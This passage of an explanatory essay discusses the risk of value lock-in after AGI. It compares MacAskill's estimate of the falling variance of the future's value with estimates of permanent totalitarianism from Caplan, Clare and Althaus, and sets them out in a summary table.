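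In his paper on the hinge of history, MacAskill notes that a steady yearly risk of this kind also makes early generations more important, because they are more likely to live before lock-in has happened. On the other hand, a later lock-in might be better informed. Educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was part of the natural order. If somebody had locked in their values, nobody could have corrected those beliefs. MacAskill thinks that people today probably have serious moral blind spots too, and that later generations will know more.

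The length of the window may affect when lock-in happens and whose values it preserves more than whether it happens at all. A surge of technological progress within decades of AGI would give the people and companies in charge at that time unusual influence, before anyone had much chance to examine their values.

### Estimates of how likely lock-in is

In his 2025 essay, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from humans, so those other causes would remove more than a sixth of the present variance.

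The estimated one-third fall in variance could come from a one in three chance of complete lock-in, but it could also come from many partial changes. Suppose the future will be either excellent (a value of 1) or worthless (0), with a 50% chance of each, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The expected variance would fall by a third if there were a one in three chance that this century settled the outcome completely and a two in three chance that it changed nothing. It would also fall by a third if this century's events changed the chance of an excellent future to either 79% or 21%.

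The estimate is MacAskill's overall judgement. He supports it by citing the forecasting site Metaculus, which put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100, and he thinks AGI will more likely than not lead to explosive technological and industrial growth. He then argues that new means of control would appear and that somebody would probably use them. The forecasts support only the claim that AGI will arrive. The later steps depend on how rivals, governments and the public would respond, and there is far less evidence about that.

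In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape now but which may one day cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious that society is currently so easy to shape, or that history tends to move from flexibility to rigidity. In the 2025 essay, MacAskill replies to such doubts with a comparison to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. The ball settles because friction slows it, however, and the end of a short window would slow only one source of change, technological progress. Hanson's doubts that any single power will take over, or keep its values fixed if it does, apply to the other sources.

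In *Beyond Existential Risk*, lock-in means that civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or becomes bound to end up in one. This is stricter than the uncertainty definition. The paper describes lock-in this century as "reasonably likely" and at least as likely as extinction.

Estimates for a permanent totalitarian government are much lower. In a post on Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than 13 years, and asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by accident. He puts the chance of perpetual totalitarianism within the next 1,000 years at 5%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. One of his reasons is that if every government were totalitarian, people would have no freer country to compare with their own. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, and Stephen Clare, who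 wrote the article, puts it at about 1 in 30,000. In a short response on the Effective Altruism Forum, Althaus considers a broader outcome considerably more likely, in which a totalitarian regime controls a substantial part of humanity's future.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Fall in the expected variance of the future's value this century | About a third |
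| *Beyond Existential Risk* | Lock-in of any kind this century | "Reasonably likely" |
| Caplan | Perpetual totalitarianism within 1,000 years | 5% |
| Clare | A totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely | About 1 in 30,000 |
| Althaus | A totalitarian regime controlling a substantial part of humanity's future | Considerably higher than Clare's figure |

These estimates can differ greatly without contradicting each other. A democratic constitution that lasted forever, or a permanent division of space among rival powers, would count as lock-in but not as totalitarianism. None of the estimates compares a short window with a long one, so they can't show how much a short window would add to the risk.

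Caplan's and Clare's figures for much the same outcome differ by a factor of 1,500. Clare is optimistic partly because a stable totalitarian superpower would be bad for every other country, which gives the others a strong incentive to prevent it. Althaus suspects that he and Clare disagree about this. The incentive would matter more if power shifted slowly. If a six-month lead could make one country's AI 64 times as capable as its rivals', the others might recognise the danger but not have time to form an alliance against it.
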